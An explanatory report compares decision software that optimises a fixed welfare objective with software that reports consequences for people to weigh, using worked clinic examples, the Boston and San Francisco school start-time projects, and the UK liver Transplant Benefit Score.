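# Should AI decision systems optimise a fixed welfare function or report consequences for people to weigh?

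## What it means to optimise an objective or to report consequences

A decision system is software that makes, ranks or informs choices affecting people. Transplant services use such systems to allocate donor organs, school districts to plan timetables, courts to gauge the risk of releasing a defendant, and lenders to screen applicants. Some use a short statistical formula, while others run large optimisation programs or put the case to a language model. Whatever the method, somebody has to decide whether the software should output the option that scores best on a formula or report what each option would do, so that people can decide which they prefer.

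The formula in the first answer is an *objective function*, whose value the system is designed to maximise or minimise. A *fixed-objective system* applies an objective function that someone set in advance and outputs a choice or a ranking. A *reporting system* outputs the predicted consequences of several options and leaves people to weigh them.

For example, a health authority might have money for only one of four clinic plans. Its analysts estimate how many life-years each plan would add in total, and how many of those would go to the group in the worst health.

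| Plan | Total life-years | Life-years for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 40 |
| D | 65 | 35 |

The authority can rule out plan D because C does better on both goals. The other three plans form the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which any gain on one goal means a loss on another. To choose among them, the authority needs a *weight*, a number that says how much one consequence counts against another. With a weight of $w$ on the total and $1-w$ on the worst-off group, each plan's score is a straight line in $w$: $10+90w$ for A, $30+60w$ for B, and $40+30w$ for C. Plan A scores highest when $w$ is above 2/3, B when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C when it is below 1/3. Plan D, at $35+30w$, scores five points below C at every weight.

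A life-year for someone in the worst-off group counts for $w+(1-w)=1$, because the total already includes that group, and a life-year for anyone else counts for $w$. Moving from B to A takes 20 life-years from the worst-off group and gives 30 to everyone else, which is a gain only if $w>2/3$. With $w=0.8$, a fixed-objective system prints the letter A, while a reporting system prints the table without the last row.

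### Predicting, weighing, choosing

Both systems need the numbers in the table, and in both cases the result is a plan. A decision has three parts: predicting the consequences of each option, weighting them, and choosing. The specifications differ over who or what does the weighting and choosing.

Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, ran a small experiment that separates predicting consequences from weighing them. They trained a standard statistical model on 800 people from a German credit dataset to estimate each person's chance of repaying a loan. The remaining 200 served as new applicants, with randomly drawn loan requests and a bank that had too little money to meet them all. An applicant's benefit was the size of the loan multiplied by the estimated chance of repayment. Maximising the sum of benefits gave older applicants a larger share of what they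 had asked for than applicants under 35. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of benefits, which gives more weight to small loans to people who would otherwise get little, narrowed the gap and reduced overall lending. Both runs used the same repayment estimates, so the difference in who got the money came from the change in objective.

Chen and Hooker also describe a design that combines prediction and welfare in a single objective. Training minimises prediction error minus some multiple of social welfare, and the trained model outputs loan decisions directly. This may work well as engineering, but the multiple is also a weight, and an applicant who sees only the decision cannot tell how much of it was forecast and how much was preference.

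Predictions of a policy's effects deserve as much suspicion as the weights given to those effects. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that welfare economics has paid attention to values but until recently largely ignored how little planners know about the effects of their policies. Suppose the authority has fixed $w=0.6$, so that B wins with 66 points, but the analysts were wrong about B, which would really give the worst-off group 20 life-years instead of 30. B's score then drops to 62, and A wins with 64. People who see the table can at least ask how reliable the estimate of 30 is, but people who are told only "B" don't know about that estimate.

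The table also involves value judgements. The *target variable*, the measurable quantity a system predicts, may differ from what its designers care about. For example, life-years leave out pain and the burden of travelling to a distant clinic. Analysts choose the table's columns, and a consequence without a column will usually get no weight.

### Welfare functions, and why welfare is not wealth

When the objective is the good of everyone affected, economists call the formula a *social welfare function*: a rule that turns the well-being of all those people into one score, so that one can rank outcomes. Write $u_1,\dots,u_n$ for the well-being of $n$ people. Three rules come up again and again:

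$$W_{\text{sum}}=u_1+u_2+\dots+u_n$$

$$W_{\text{priority}}=g(u_1)+g(u_2)+\dots+g(u_n)$$

$$W_{\text{min}}=\min(u_1,u_2,\dots,u_n)$$

The first is the utilitarian sum. The second is *prioritarian*, meaning that $g$ rises more and more slowly as well-being increases, so a given improvement adds more to the score when it goes to someone badly off. The third, *maximin*, depends only on the well-being of the worst-off person. Leximin refines maximin by breaking ties using the second worst off, then the third.

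*Prioritarianism in Practice* (Adler and Norheim 2022) retells a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, with numbers from Derek Parfit, in which the rules select different options. A family must move to the city or to a suburb. In the city the healthy child would have a well-being of 20 and the sick child, who could get treatment there, 10. In the suburb the figures would be 25 and 9. The sum is 30 for the city and 34 for the suburb, so the utilitarian rule selects the suburb. Maximin selects the city, because the worse-off child would have 10 there and 9 in the suburb. The prioritarian answer depends on $g$. With logarithms the suburb still wins. With $g(u)=-1/u$, which bends more sharply, the city wins narrowly. Both are cases of what Chen and Hooker call alpha fairness, in which one number, $\alpha$, sets the emphasis on equality: zero gives the plain sum, one gives logarithms, two gives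 $-1/u$, and as $\alpha$ grows towards infinity the rule becomes maximin. Here the selection changes from the suburb to the city at a value of $\alpha$ between one and two, so the choice of $\alpha$ can determine where the family lives.

Each rule has a well-known problem. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that the sum gives the same score to a world where half the people have a well-being of 1 and half have 0 as to a world where everybody has 0.5, and that the minimum is zero whenever a single person is at zero, whatever happens to the rest. The law professor Matthew Adler raises a related objection to leximin in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024). Adler considers a "leaky" transfer, in which a better-off person gives up a great deal and a worse-off person receives very little of it. Leximin ranks the transfer as an improvement however much leaks away,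 so long as the giver still ends up above the point where the receiver began. Adler prefers the prioritarian family because it can strike a balance, though this flexibility means that someone has to choose $g$.

All these rules also require comparing well-being between people. Adler grants that the framework fails if such comparisons are impossible, and *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a paper on triage, assumes in its model that they are possible. Theorems link the rules to axioms, but someone still has to accept the axioms. Adler treats the choice of function as an ethical one and holds that the legal authority to make it will lie with particular officials or institutions. His examples include an elected president and a legislature, but he does not mention software suppliers.

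The clinic score mixes two of the rules. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) discusses the general form, a weighted average of the utilitarian and maximin objectives. The score matches Adler's functions only loosely, because they take people's final, lifetime well-being as input, while the clinic table lists gains in life-years.

*Wealth maximisation* means choosing the option with the largest total gain in money, whoever receives it. Traditional benefit-cost analysis, as Adler defines it, does this by expressing each person's gain or loss as a sum of money and adding up the sums unweighted. But an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes that the worth of an extra pound halves when consumption doubles (an elasticity of 1.0). The Treasury uses this figure to compare benefits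 across time, but the same arithmetic can be used to compare people. An extra pound is then worth four times as much to someone who spends £10,000 a year as to someone who spends £40,000. A scheme that brings the richer person £150 and costs the poorer one £100 therefore raises wealth by £50 but lowers welfare. With an elasticity of 1.5, the highest estimate the Treasury lists, the pound would be worth eight times as much to the poorer person. Whether to use money as the measure despite this is still disputed in health care and regulation.

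### When the weights come in

People can fix weights before the software searches for options, choose among options after the search, or steer while it is going on.

To optimise an objective, a designer needs to get numbers from people. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this for the allocation of donor hearts. It elicits weights from each stakeholder, puts them on a common scale, averages them, and proposes the average as the objective for the allocation policy. The paper shows that this amounts to maximising the sum of the stakeholders' own utilities. However, averaging can select a plan that was nobody's first choice. If three members of the clinic board put $w$ at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, two of them want plan A and one wants plan C, but the average is 0.63 and the system prints B. Nobody on the board has looked at B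 and agreed to it, though it may be a fair compromise.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe when it is a mistake to fix the weights on different objectives before planning. Sometimes the weights become known only later. A transport planner may have to trade travel time against pollution credits whose price changes daily, so it helps to compute a set of plans in advance and pick one when the price is known. In what they call the *decision support* scenario, the weights are never specified. A new train line would speed up journeys but spoil a beautiful view, and the designer cannot put a number on the view. Setting weights is even harder when the decision belongs to a committee or a legislature whose members want different things. Roijers and colleagues concede that one could measure the loss of the view by the fall in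 nearby house prices, but they argue that setting weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. So the software should discard the plans that no weighting would favour and show people the rest.

On their account, the user still applies a weight, perhaps without stating it. A board that picks B from the clinic table acts as if $w$ lay between 1/3 and 2/3.

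Or the board may have acted on a preference that no weighted sum can express. Suppose B gave the worst-off group only 15 life-years. It would still be on the Pareto front, since it beats C on the total and A on the worst off, and a board might well want it as a middle course. Yet for every value of $w$, either A or C scores higher. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who prefers a site yielding some of each of two minerals, to please two sets of clients, when every weighted sum favours a site with only one. A reporting system that finds its options by running through the possible weights would also leave out the middle course.

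The climate model JUSTICE reports consequences on a large scale. It identifies Pareto-optimal policies, tests them under different assumptions about the economy and the climate, and shows how their effects fall on different people (*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Such reports can contain too many options for people to weigh. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) observe that a problem with five objectives can leave hundreds of options on the front, and that even three or four objectives are enough to overwhelm decision-makers. They add that few researchers have studied who these decision-makers are or what help they need. Someone will have to shorten the list, and choosing which options to keep also involves weighing their consequences.

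Interactive search is meant to avoid both a blind guess and an endless list of options. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), by a researcher at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.com, describes a tool in which a language model turns plain requests into weights, targets or limits, and an ordinary optimisation program then does the search. In one worked session, a user asked for a balance between cost and delivery time and got a plan costing €9,000 with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user then asked for something nearer 30 minutes and got 34 minutes for €25,000. That was too expensive, so the user asked for something in between and got 35 minutes for €14,000.

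In the first step of this conversation, the language model took "balance" to mean equal weights, and the program applied them after putting cost and time on a common scale. Costs in the list of options ran from €5,000 to €101,000 and times from 30 to 50 minutes, so equal weights valued one minute of average delivery time at €4,800. The user never chose that value, and it would have been different if the list had not included the most expensive option. The user also did not see that a 30-minute plan existed, at €100,000. Ceyhan reports outright errors in translating preferences when the tool worked on the company's historical courier data, and concludes that users should be able to see the parameters and correct them.

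### Weighing once and weighing every case

The clinic board makes one decision about a policy. Many public decisions recur thousands of times, and for these the authority can weigh the consequences once, when it sets the policy, or let someone weigh them in each case.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the automation of student grants in the Netherlands. At first, officials decided each application on its merits. They often knew the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. From the mid-1960s, computers took over one step after another, and each time the agency had to write down rules for what had been a matter of judgement.

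Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions by 2014 and decide some 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. They argue that discretion has moved from case workers to the people who turn legislation into software. But they also cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff keep some freedom of interpretation and that the technology hides it.

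Setting the weights once, in a written rule, treats like cases alike, and people can publish and dispute the rule. It also repeats any mistake in every case and leaves little room for applicants whose situations nobody foresaw. Weighing case by case leaves that room, but officials can still use the same weight in each case. The grant officials gave women less than men on the ground that a woman could sew her own clothes. They applied that weight to one applicant after another, though no legislature had voted on it.

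The weights in a fixed-objective system are normally set once, for all cases. People can use a reporting system either to weigh a single case or to choose weights for all future ones. In an example from *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a patient weighs a single case by comparing treatments by their chance of a cure and their side effects. A board that studies the clinic table and then adopts $w=0.5$ for all future plans has used a reporting system to set up a fixed-objective one.

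### Who has to answer for the weights

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly than ordinary speech, where it means little more than good behaviour. In Bovens's definition, an *actor*, such as an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on this last element because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely handing over information. Consequences include fines, but also a forced resignation or a decision that the forum blocks. Openness is therefore not enough, since an agency can publish everything without having to answer to any particular forum.

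*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) applies the definition to automated decisions, along with Bovens's five kinds of forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social). *Accountability Capture* (2025) adds that almost any sort of record can support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. By that test, the clinic table and a written value of $w$ are useful records, but the letter A on its own is a poor one.

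A system with a fixed objective can be easier to hold accountable than one that reports consequences. If a board chooses A from the table and gives no reasons, its critics have to guess what weight it used, whereas they can challenge a published $w=0.8$ directly. So the same four questions apply to any system: who set the weights, when, whether they published them, and who can challenge them. If a clinic plan comes out of purchased software, a contractor might have set the weights two years before anyone drew up the plans and never published them, and nobody outside the authority might be able to challenge them. If a board chooses the same plan from the table at an open meeting, its members might set the weights that evening and publish them only as far as the minutes give reasons, and an auditor or the voters might be able to challenge them.

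## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

In 2017 the Boston public schools tried to change their start times and gave up within weeks. San Francisco drew up new start times for all its public schools in early 2021 and introduced them that August. Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin worked on the software for both districts, in Boston as doctoral students at MIT. The two projects offer a rough comparison between optimising an objective and reporting options, though the cities differed in much more than their software.

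School hours are hard to set because schools share buses. A bus that drops pupils at a school opening at 7:30 can then serve a second school at 8:30 and a third at 9:30, so a district that staggers its hours needs fewer buses. Parents and staff preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but opening every school around then would have been extremely expensive, according to Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017).

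### How the Boston software worked

Before the MIT team arrived, staff in Boston planned bus routes by hand for 125 public schools and more than 80 private and charter schools. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the algorithm that took over this work. It first assigns each child to a stop within walking distance, using as few stops as possible. It then builds trips for one school at a time. Each trip starts at a random stop, and the algorithm keeps adding whichever stop adds the least time until the bus is full or the ride gets too long. After generating many possible trips this way, it selects a small set that covers every stop.

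The best routes for one school may be bad for the district, because a bus on a long trip arrives too late to serve another school. So the algorithm keeps several sets of trips for each school, some with few buses and long rides and others with more buses and shorter rides. It then chooses one set per school so that buses can serve as many schools as possible one after another, and finally gives each bus its timetable for the day. In the researchers' tests on made-up districts, the algorithm needed 20 per cent fewer buses when it kept two sets per school instead of one.

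For Boston, this produced a plan with 530 buses, compared with 650 in the manual plan. The district removed only 50 in the first year, to ease the transition, and saved about $5 million a year. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Officials could also use the algorithm to find out what a different rule would cost. Pupils of any age could previously be required to walk half a mile to their stop. K-12 Dive reports that the district shortened the distance after running the algorithm and finding that doing so for younger children would cost little. Most pupils now walk no more than a fifth of a mile.

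Start times are a harder problem, because every change to them also changes the best routes. Nobody could compute full routes for every possible timetable, so the researchers used a stand-in for transport cost that looks at two trips at a time. If a bus that finishes one trip could begin the other after a gap of $\Delta t$ minutes, the pair gets the cost

$$c=\frac{\Delta t-\bar T}{\bar T}\qquad\text{for } 0\le\Delta t<\bar T,$$

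where $\bar T$ is the longest gap that still counts as a good connection. The cost is zero if the gap is longer or if one bus cannot serve both trips. With $\bar T$ at 30 minutes, say, an immediate connection scores −1 and a 15-minute gap −0.5, and lower is better. Adding up these costs for all the trips of two schools shows how well a given pair of start times fits together. A further term favours spreading start times across the morning.

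The district's other goals take the same form, as a cost for giving a school a certain time or for giving two schools a certain pair of times. A high school that starts before 8:00 can carry a high cost, and so can any move away from a school's present hours. Equity between two groups of schools enters as the squared difference between their average costs. The program then looks for the start times $t_S$ that minimise

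$$\sum_{\alpha}\eta_\alpha\sum_{S,S'}c^{\alpha}_{S,t_S,S',t_{S'}}$$

where $\alpha$ runs over the goals, $S$ and $S'$ over the schools, and $\eta_\alpha$ is the weight on each goal. It takes a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding all the others still, and repeats this until nothing improves.

The district set the weights, but first it had to decide which goals to include. It had asked parents and staff to rate start times at 15-minute intervals between 7:00 and 9:30, and it gave parents' answers twice the weight of staff answers. The researchers drew a curve showing how many buses it would take to raise the average rating. (American organ officials also used trade-off curves to choose the weights for allocating lungs.) Each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens of buses and tens of millions of dollars. Parents at the same school also disagreed so much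 that any time would have had supporters and critics. The district therefore stopped trying to maximise the average rating and turned to broader goals from a public consultation: later starts for high schools, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education pupils, and savings to spend in classrooms, all "in an equitable manner".

Boston's process combined a fixed objective with reports of consequences. The curve was one such report, and the researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district. Officials compared several complete scenarios before they picked one, but they had to ask the researchers to show them the effect of any change, and each run took about 30 minutes. The researchers' published comparison labels the district's chosen scenario "Optimal". The scenario is optimal only relative to a set of weights, and *From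 School Buses to Start Times* gives the formula and the goals but not the values of $\eta$.

### The vote and the protests

On 6 December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy under which, according to Bertsimas and colleagues, all future start times should optimise the goals from the consultation. In this report's terms, the committee voted for an objective function, but families judged the plan by the list of new times it produced for 125 schools.

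The list would have changed the hours of about 85 per cent of schools, by a median of one hour, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. High school students had the most to gain. The share who started before 8:00 would have fallen from 74 to 6 per cent. Research links such early starts to poor sleep, lower achievement and more traffic accidents. The share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 would have fallen from 33 to 15 per cent. Estimated savings range from $12 million to $18 million.

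By the district's measures, poorer pupils also stood to gain. Under the old timetable, elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods (the correlation between income and start time was 0.78), and disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. The law professor Ellen Goodman gives the district's figures by race in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). Under the old timetable, 39 per cent of white students started between 8:00 and 9:00, and they were the only group for whom this was the most common start time. Under the plan, about 54 per cent of every major racial group would have started between those hours.

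The changes would have hurt mostly younger children and their parents. Seventeen elementary schools faced a change of two hours or more, and some would have gone from a 9:30 start to 7:15. A school day that begins that early can end at 1:15, so the children would need care in the afternoon. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* quotes the Boston writer Johannah Haney, who calculated that after-school care for two children at one YMCA cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

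These burdens explain why the local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, opposed a plan that officials had presented as a gain for equity. It argued that parents of colour were more often in low-wage jobs with inflexible hours and would find the new times harder to manage. The plan was fair by the district's measure, which compared the start times each group would get but not how hard those times would be for families to live with. The same early finish is an inconvenience for a household that can pay for childcare and a serious loss for one that cannot. The target variable was wrong, or at least incomplete, and no choice of weights on start times alone would have fixed it.

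Goodman reports that the MIT team noticed how many critics at the committee's meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, which had benefited from the old hours. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and the council president, Michelle Wu, promised to vote against the schools' budget if the plan went ahead. This pressure led the superintendent, Tommy Chang, to announce a pause and more public meetings, and within two weeks of the vote the district had shelved the plan.

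This was a form of accountability by Bovens's definition, since the critics demanded a justification, judged it inadequate and blocked the decision. There were also consequences for Chang and the School Committee. Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* records that Chang was gone six months later, and that the city council held a hearing on replacing the committee, which the mayor appoints, with an elected one. But parents could challenge the weights only by blocking the whole timetable. Goodman argues that families should have had a tool showing how changing one school's start time would affect all the others. The district's contest for the software had not asked for such a tool, so the winners had no reason to build one.

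### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020 the chief of operations of San Francisco's public schools asked Delarue for help. The district had 133 schools with as many as 18 different start times, and a state law required many of them to start later. Delarue had concluded from Boston that a schedule had to keep bus costs under control, but that letting people who knew the district explore the options mattered more. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, the researchers began looking for schedules that were good enough instead of the best one. They replaced the Boston cost model with a much simpler approximation of transport costs, and could then produce a schedule in tens of seconds.

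The researchers call this approach *interactive optimisation*. Lian's abstract for *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* lists its parts: an algorithm that can solve the problem quickly once it has some objectives, a method for generating many different near-optimal schedules, and an interface for exploring them. The interface was a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes for the constraints they cared about and got back the best schedules that met them, out of a few thousand reasonable ones.

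With weights, enough of one consequence can outweigh any other, whereas ticking a constraint removes every schedule that breaks it, however cheap. Constraints can also allow compromises that a weighted sum misses. In the variant of the clinic table where plan B gives the worst-off group only 15 life-years, no value of $w$ selects plan B. But an official who asks for at least 12 life-years for that group, and then for the largest total, gets plan B. However, a constraint can add a lot to the cost of a schedule without anyone noticing, unless the official unticks it and compares the results, which is easy when a run takes seconds.

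By April 2021 the district had a new timetable, under which every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, and many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together. It saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport. Allowing more start times would probably have saved little more. In one of the Boston team's simulated districts, the best timetable needed 136 buses with three start times and 134 with a start allowed every five minutes.

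San Francisco's officials weighed the consequences during the search by accepting and rejecting schedules over about four months. But the researchers had made one important choice for them by deciding how far a reasonable schedule could be from the cheapest one. It is less clear how much families took part. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) includes parents and principals among the tools' users, while UVA Darden describes a tool for policymakers.

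A year after the change, the district surveyed parents and staff. The published version of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Lian and Martin, describes a survey of about 27,000 people and presents it as evidence that the approach works. That figure may be the number of people the district asked, not the number who answered, because Patel (2023) analysed 6,304 responses in *Surprise?*, a student project at Georgia Tech. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a majority of elementary school families and staff approved of the changes.

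Average satisfaction in Patel's data was 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), a little better than neutral. It was 3.68 among Pacific Islander respondents, 3.41 among Asian, 3.24 among white, 2.98 among African American and 2.90 among American Indian or Alaskan Native respondents. Differences by outcome were far larger, with parents averaging 4.09 if their school got their first choice of time, 2.73 if it got their second and 1.84 if it got their third. Satisfaction also fell by about 0.03 for every minute later a school's start moved, or nearly a point for half an hour.

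Respondents seem to have rated the start time they got, so the survey is weak evidence about how the district chose it. If an algorithm had picked the timetable without any spreadsheet and given as many families their first choice, the ratings might have been just as high. The survey does show that most respondents found the new hours tolerable, which could not be said of Boston's.

### Why the analysts should get out of the way

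Delarue, Lian and Martin also model mathematically how officials and researchers work together. Officials cannot solve the scheduling problem themselves, and the researchers who can solve it rely on them to explain what the district needs. Officials often find out what they want only when they see a schedule they dislike, so each side spends much of its time waiting for the other. The model's main result is that reducing the two sides' dependence on each other helps more than making either side more productive, which suggests investing in interactive tools before faster algorithms.

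In a hypothetical example, officials need 20 rounds of revision, and each round waits for a weekly meeting with the researchers, so the work takes 20 weeks. Cutting the computing time from 30 minutes to 30 seconds per round would save less than ten hours in total, and the work would still take 20 weeks. If officials could make the revisions themselves, at ten minutes each, they would finish in an afternoon.

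The tool depended on speed, so the contrast between the two is a little overdrawn. Few officials would have ticked and unticked boxes if every click had meant waiting half an hour. San Francisco gave up precision about bus costs for that speed, which seems a good trade because enrolment changes every year anyway.

A more serious limitation is that the model describes two teams with a shared goal, whereas Boston's plan broke down because families, who were on neither team, rejected it. Officials and researchers had worked together for months and reached a timetable they were happy to defend. A spreadsheet for officials would have helped only if it had led them to notice a 7:15 start for small children and take it seriously, or if they had shared it with parents.

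Drossman and colleagues take the idea further by replacing the spreadsheet with a language model that discusses the timetable in English and runs the optimisation itself. They tested it on ten San Francisco schools, with other language models playing principals, parents and transport staff. Each simulated person scored timetables using a formula hidden from the system. The system found the highest-scoring timetable 65 per cent of the time over a whole conversation, against 17 per cent when it had to answer after a single message, even if that message tried to include everything relevant. This is good evidence that people should not have to state their preferences all at once. But each simulated person had a complete set of preferences from the start, and the system dealt with one person at a time, whereas Boston's difficulty was that thousands of people wanted incompatible things.

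### Law, pandemic and the size of the change

The researchers' explanation of what went wrong in Boston has changed. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* blames the size of the change and opposition from the communities that would have lost out. *Let's Have a Conversation*, which Martin co-wrote seven years after the Boston paper, says that stakeholders felt excluded. Boston had consulted about 10,000 people and held 17 community meetings, but Goodman points out that the consultation had not made clear how each child's day would change.

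If exclusion was the problem, San Francisco's tools may deserve the credit for its success, but a state law also helped. In 2019 California decided that middle schools could not start before 8:00 or high schools before 8:30, and the district had to comply by autumn 2022. Boston's protesters won by keeping the old hours, but San Francisco's old hours were about to become illegal for many schools. The law also settled the most bitter question in advance, because only schools for younger children could start at 7:50. Parents who disliked that result could not blame the district's tools or hope to change it at a school board meeting.

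The pandemic also helped San Francisco. Its pupils were learning online in the 2020–21 school year, and Delarue described the planned reopening as a chance to start with a clean slate. Families would have needed new morning routines whatever the timetable. They had only about four months' notice of the new hours, while Boston's families would have had nine, so extra time to adjust probably doesn't explain San Francisco's success.

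San Francisco changed the schedules of all its schools, so disruption there could differ from Boston's only in how far start times moved. The ten schools in *Let's Have a Conversation* had been starting between 8:00 and 9:30, so none could move by more than an hour and 40 minutes, while some Boston schools faced changes of more than two hours. Unlike the other two explanations, smaller disruption is not an alternative to the interactive tools, because the tools let San Francisco officials see how much disruption each schedule would cause and avoid the worst. The Boston software could also penalise disruption, but any weight the district gave it was too small to prevent changes of more than two hours.

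The law and the school closures could probably explain San Francisco's success even without the software. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that the interactive approach let officials with no training in optimisation find a workable timetable for 133 schools in about four months. It is still unclear whether such a timetable would survive in a city with no legal deadline and its schools in normal session.

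### Clear objectives and political compromise

Boston's experience fits an argument made by the economist Diane Coyle. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, and in work with the computer scientist Adrian Weller, she argues that algorithms need precise objectives, while politics often depends on leaving them vague. People who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. A government can lend to struggling businesses without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or get its money back. Once it automates the loans, it has to choose one aim or put a weight on each, and people who supported the scheme may find that they disagree about its purpose.

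This fits what happened in Boston fairly well. The consultation produced goals that almost anyone could support, and the committee adopted them unanimously. That agreement ended when families saw what the goals meant for each school. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) concluded that the algorithm had, if anything, fuelled the conflict by making the choices stark.

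Yet Coyle's main example could support the other side. In 2020 the British government cancelled exams and used an algorithm to award school grades, which marked down strong pupils at schools with poor past results. The purpose was to prevent grade inflation, but ministers had not said so publicly. Coyle notes that if they had, statisticians might have warned them of the consequences. The vagueness delayed an argument until thousands of pupils had received their grades, rather than protecting a useful compromise.

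Vague policy had also harmed students in Boston. In 1990 the city promised to rotate early and late start times among schools every five years. The promise let officials avoid saying whose turn it was, and nobody enforced it. Most schools kept the same hours for nearly three decades, and poor students had the worst hours more often. Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, saw the algorithm's exposure of such privilege as an argument for transparency, according to EPIC's *Joi Ito on AI and Real World Fairness* (2018). Coyle made a similar point in Project Syndicate in 2018, writing that the clarity code requires makes old inequities harder to ignore.

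Exposing a trade-off can improve accountability even when the plan fails. After December 2017, people could ask anyone in Boston who defended the old hours to justify them, and Wu called for officials to be more open about how staggered hours affect transport costs. But the gain was limited, because the students with the worst hours still had them, and officials who have watched a superintendent leave after publishing a clear plan may well prefer to be vague.

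San Francisco automated the search for a timetable but left the trade-offs vague. Its officials could agree on a timetable for different reasons, and nobody had to put a dollar value on a later start. Coyle defends this kind of compromise, and it may be one reason they settled on a timetable so quickly. It also gives critics less to examine. A parent whose school got the family's third choice could reasonably ask what the district had put ahead of it. A record of which boxes officials ticked and which schedules they turned down would show this, but the finished timetable does not.

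## The British liver algorithm that maximises predicted life gained

Since March 2018 the National Health Service (NHS) has used a formula to decide who gets the first offer of many donated livers in the United Kingdom. Officials in Boston and San Francisco compared whole timetables before choosing one, but there is no time for that sort of discussion when a liver becomes available. Software predicts how much longer each suitable patient on the national waiting list would live with the liver than without a transplant. Staff then offer it to the patient with the largest predicted gain, which is called the *Transplant Benefit Score*. In 2023 about 700 people were waiting for a liver, and 69 had died waiting in the previous year, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*.

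### How the score ranks patients

Two statistical models produce the score. The first predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the second how long the same patient would survive after a transplant of the liver on offer. Neither looks further ahead than five years. Let $T_0$ be a patient's survival without a transplant, $T_1$ the survival with this liver, and $H$ the limit of five years, or 1,826 days. The score is then

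$$\text{score}=E[\min(T_1,H)]-E[\min(T_0,H)],$$

where $E$ is the average over the outcomes that the models predict. The limit works as a weight: each day of life up to the end of the fifth year counts as one, and each later day counts as zero. Someone who would live for 30 years after the operation therefore counts the same as someone who would live for five.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the scheme's rulebook, lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that are used to calculate a patient's score. They include the patient's age, blood tests and the size of any tumour, and the donor's age and cause of death. Because the score depends partly on the donor, it changes from one liver to the next. The transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond to an offer. Its surgeons can refuse the liver, but they cannot choose a different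 patient to receive it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records one patient who had 34 offers.

The formula covers only some livers. If a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose who gets it. Livers from donors whose brains have died go first to patients whose own livers have suddenly failed, in order of time on the list, and then to certain children and people who need several organs. Among the remaining adults, a random draw sends one liver in ten to people with "variant syndromes", a group that includes patients with unbearable itching, and the patient who has waited longest gets the offer. The rest go to people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, in order of score. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, patients chosen by score received about 2,400 of some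 6,600 liver transplants.

### Why the NHS chose benefit

The NHS considered three goals, which the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) explains for patients. If *need* comes first, the sickest patient gets the liver. This keeps deaths on the waiting list down, but the sickest may not live long afterwards. If *utility* comes first, the liver goes to whoever would live longest after the operation, and more of the sickest die waiting. The third goal, *benefit*, is the difference between survival with and without the transplant.

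Allocating a liver by need, utility or benefit can mean giving it to three different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann would live six months without the liver and three years with it, Bob one year without it and nine with it, and Carol six years without it and twelve with it. Ann would get it on need, because she would die soonest without it. Carol would get it on utility, because she would live longest with it. Bob would get it on benefit, because he would gain eight years, against six for Carol and two and a half for Ann.

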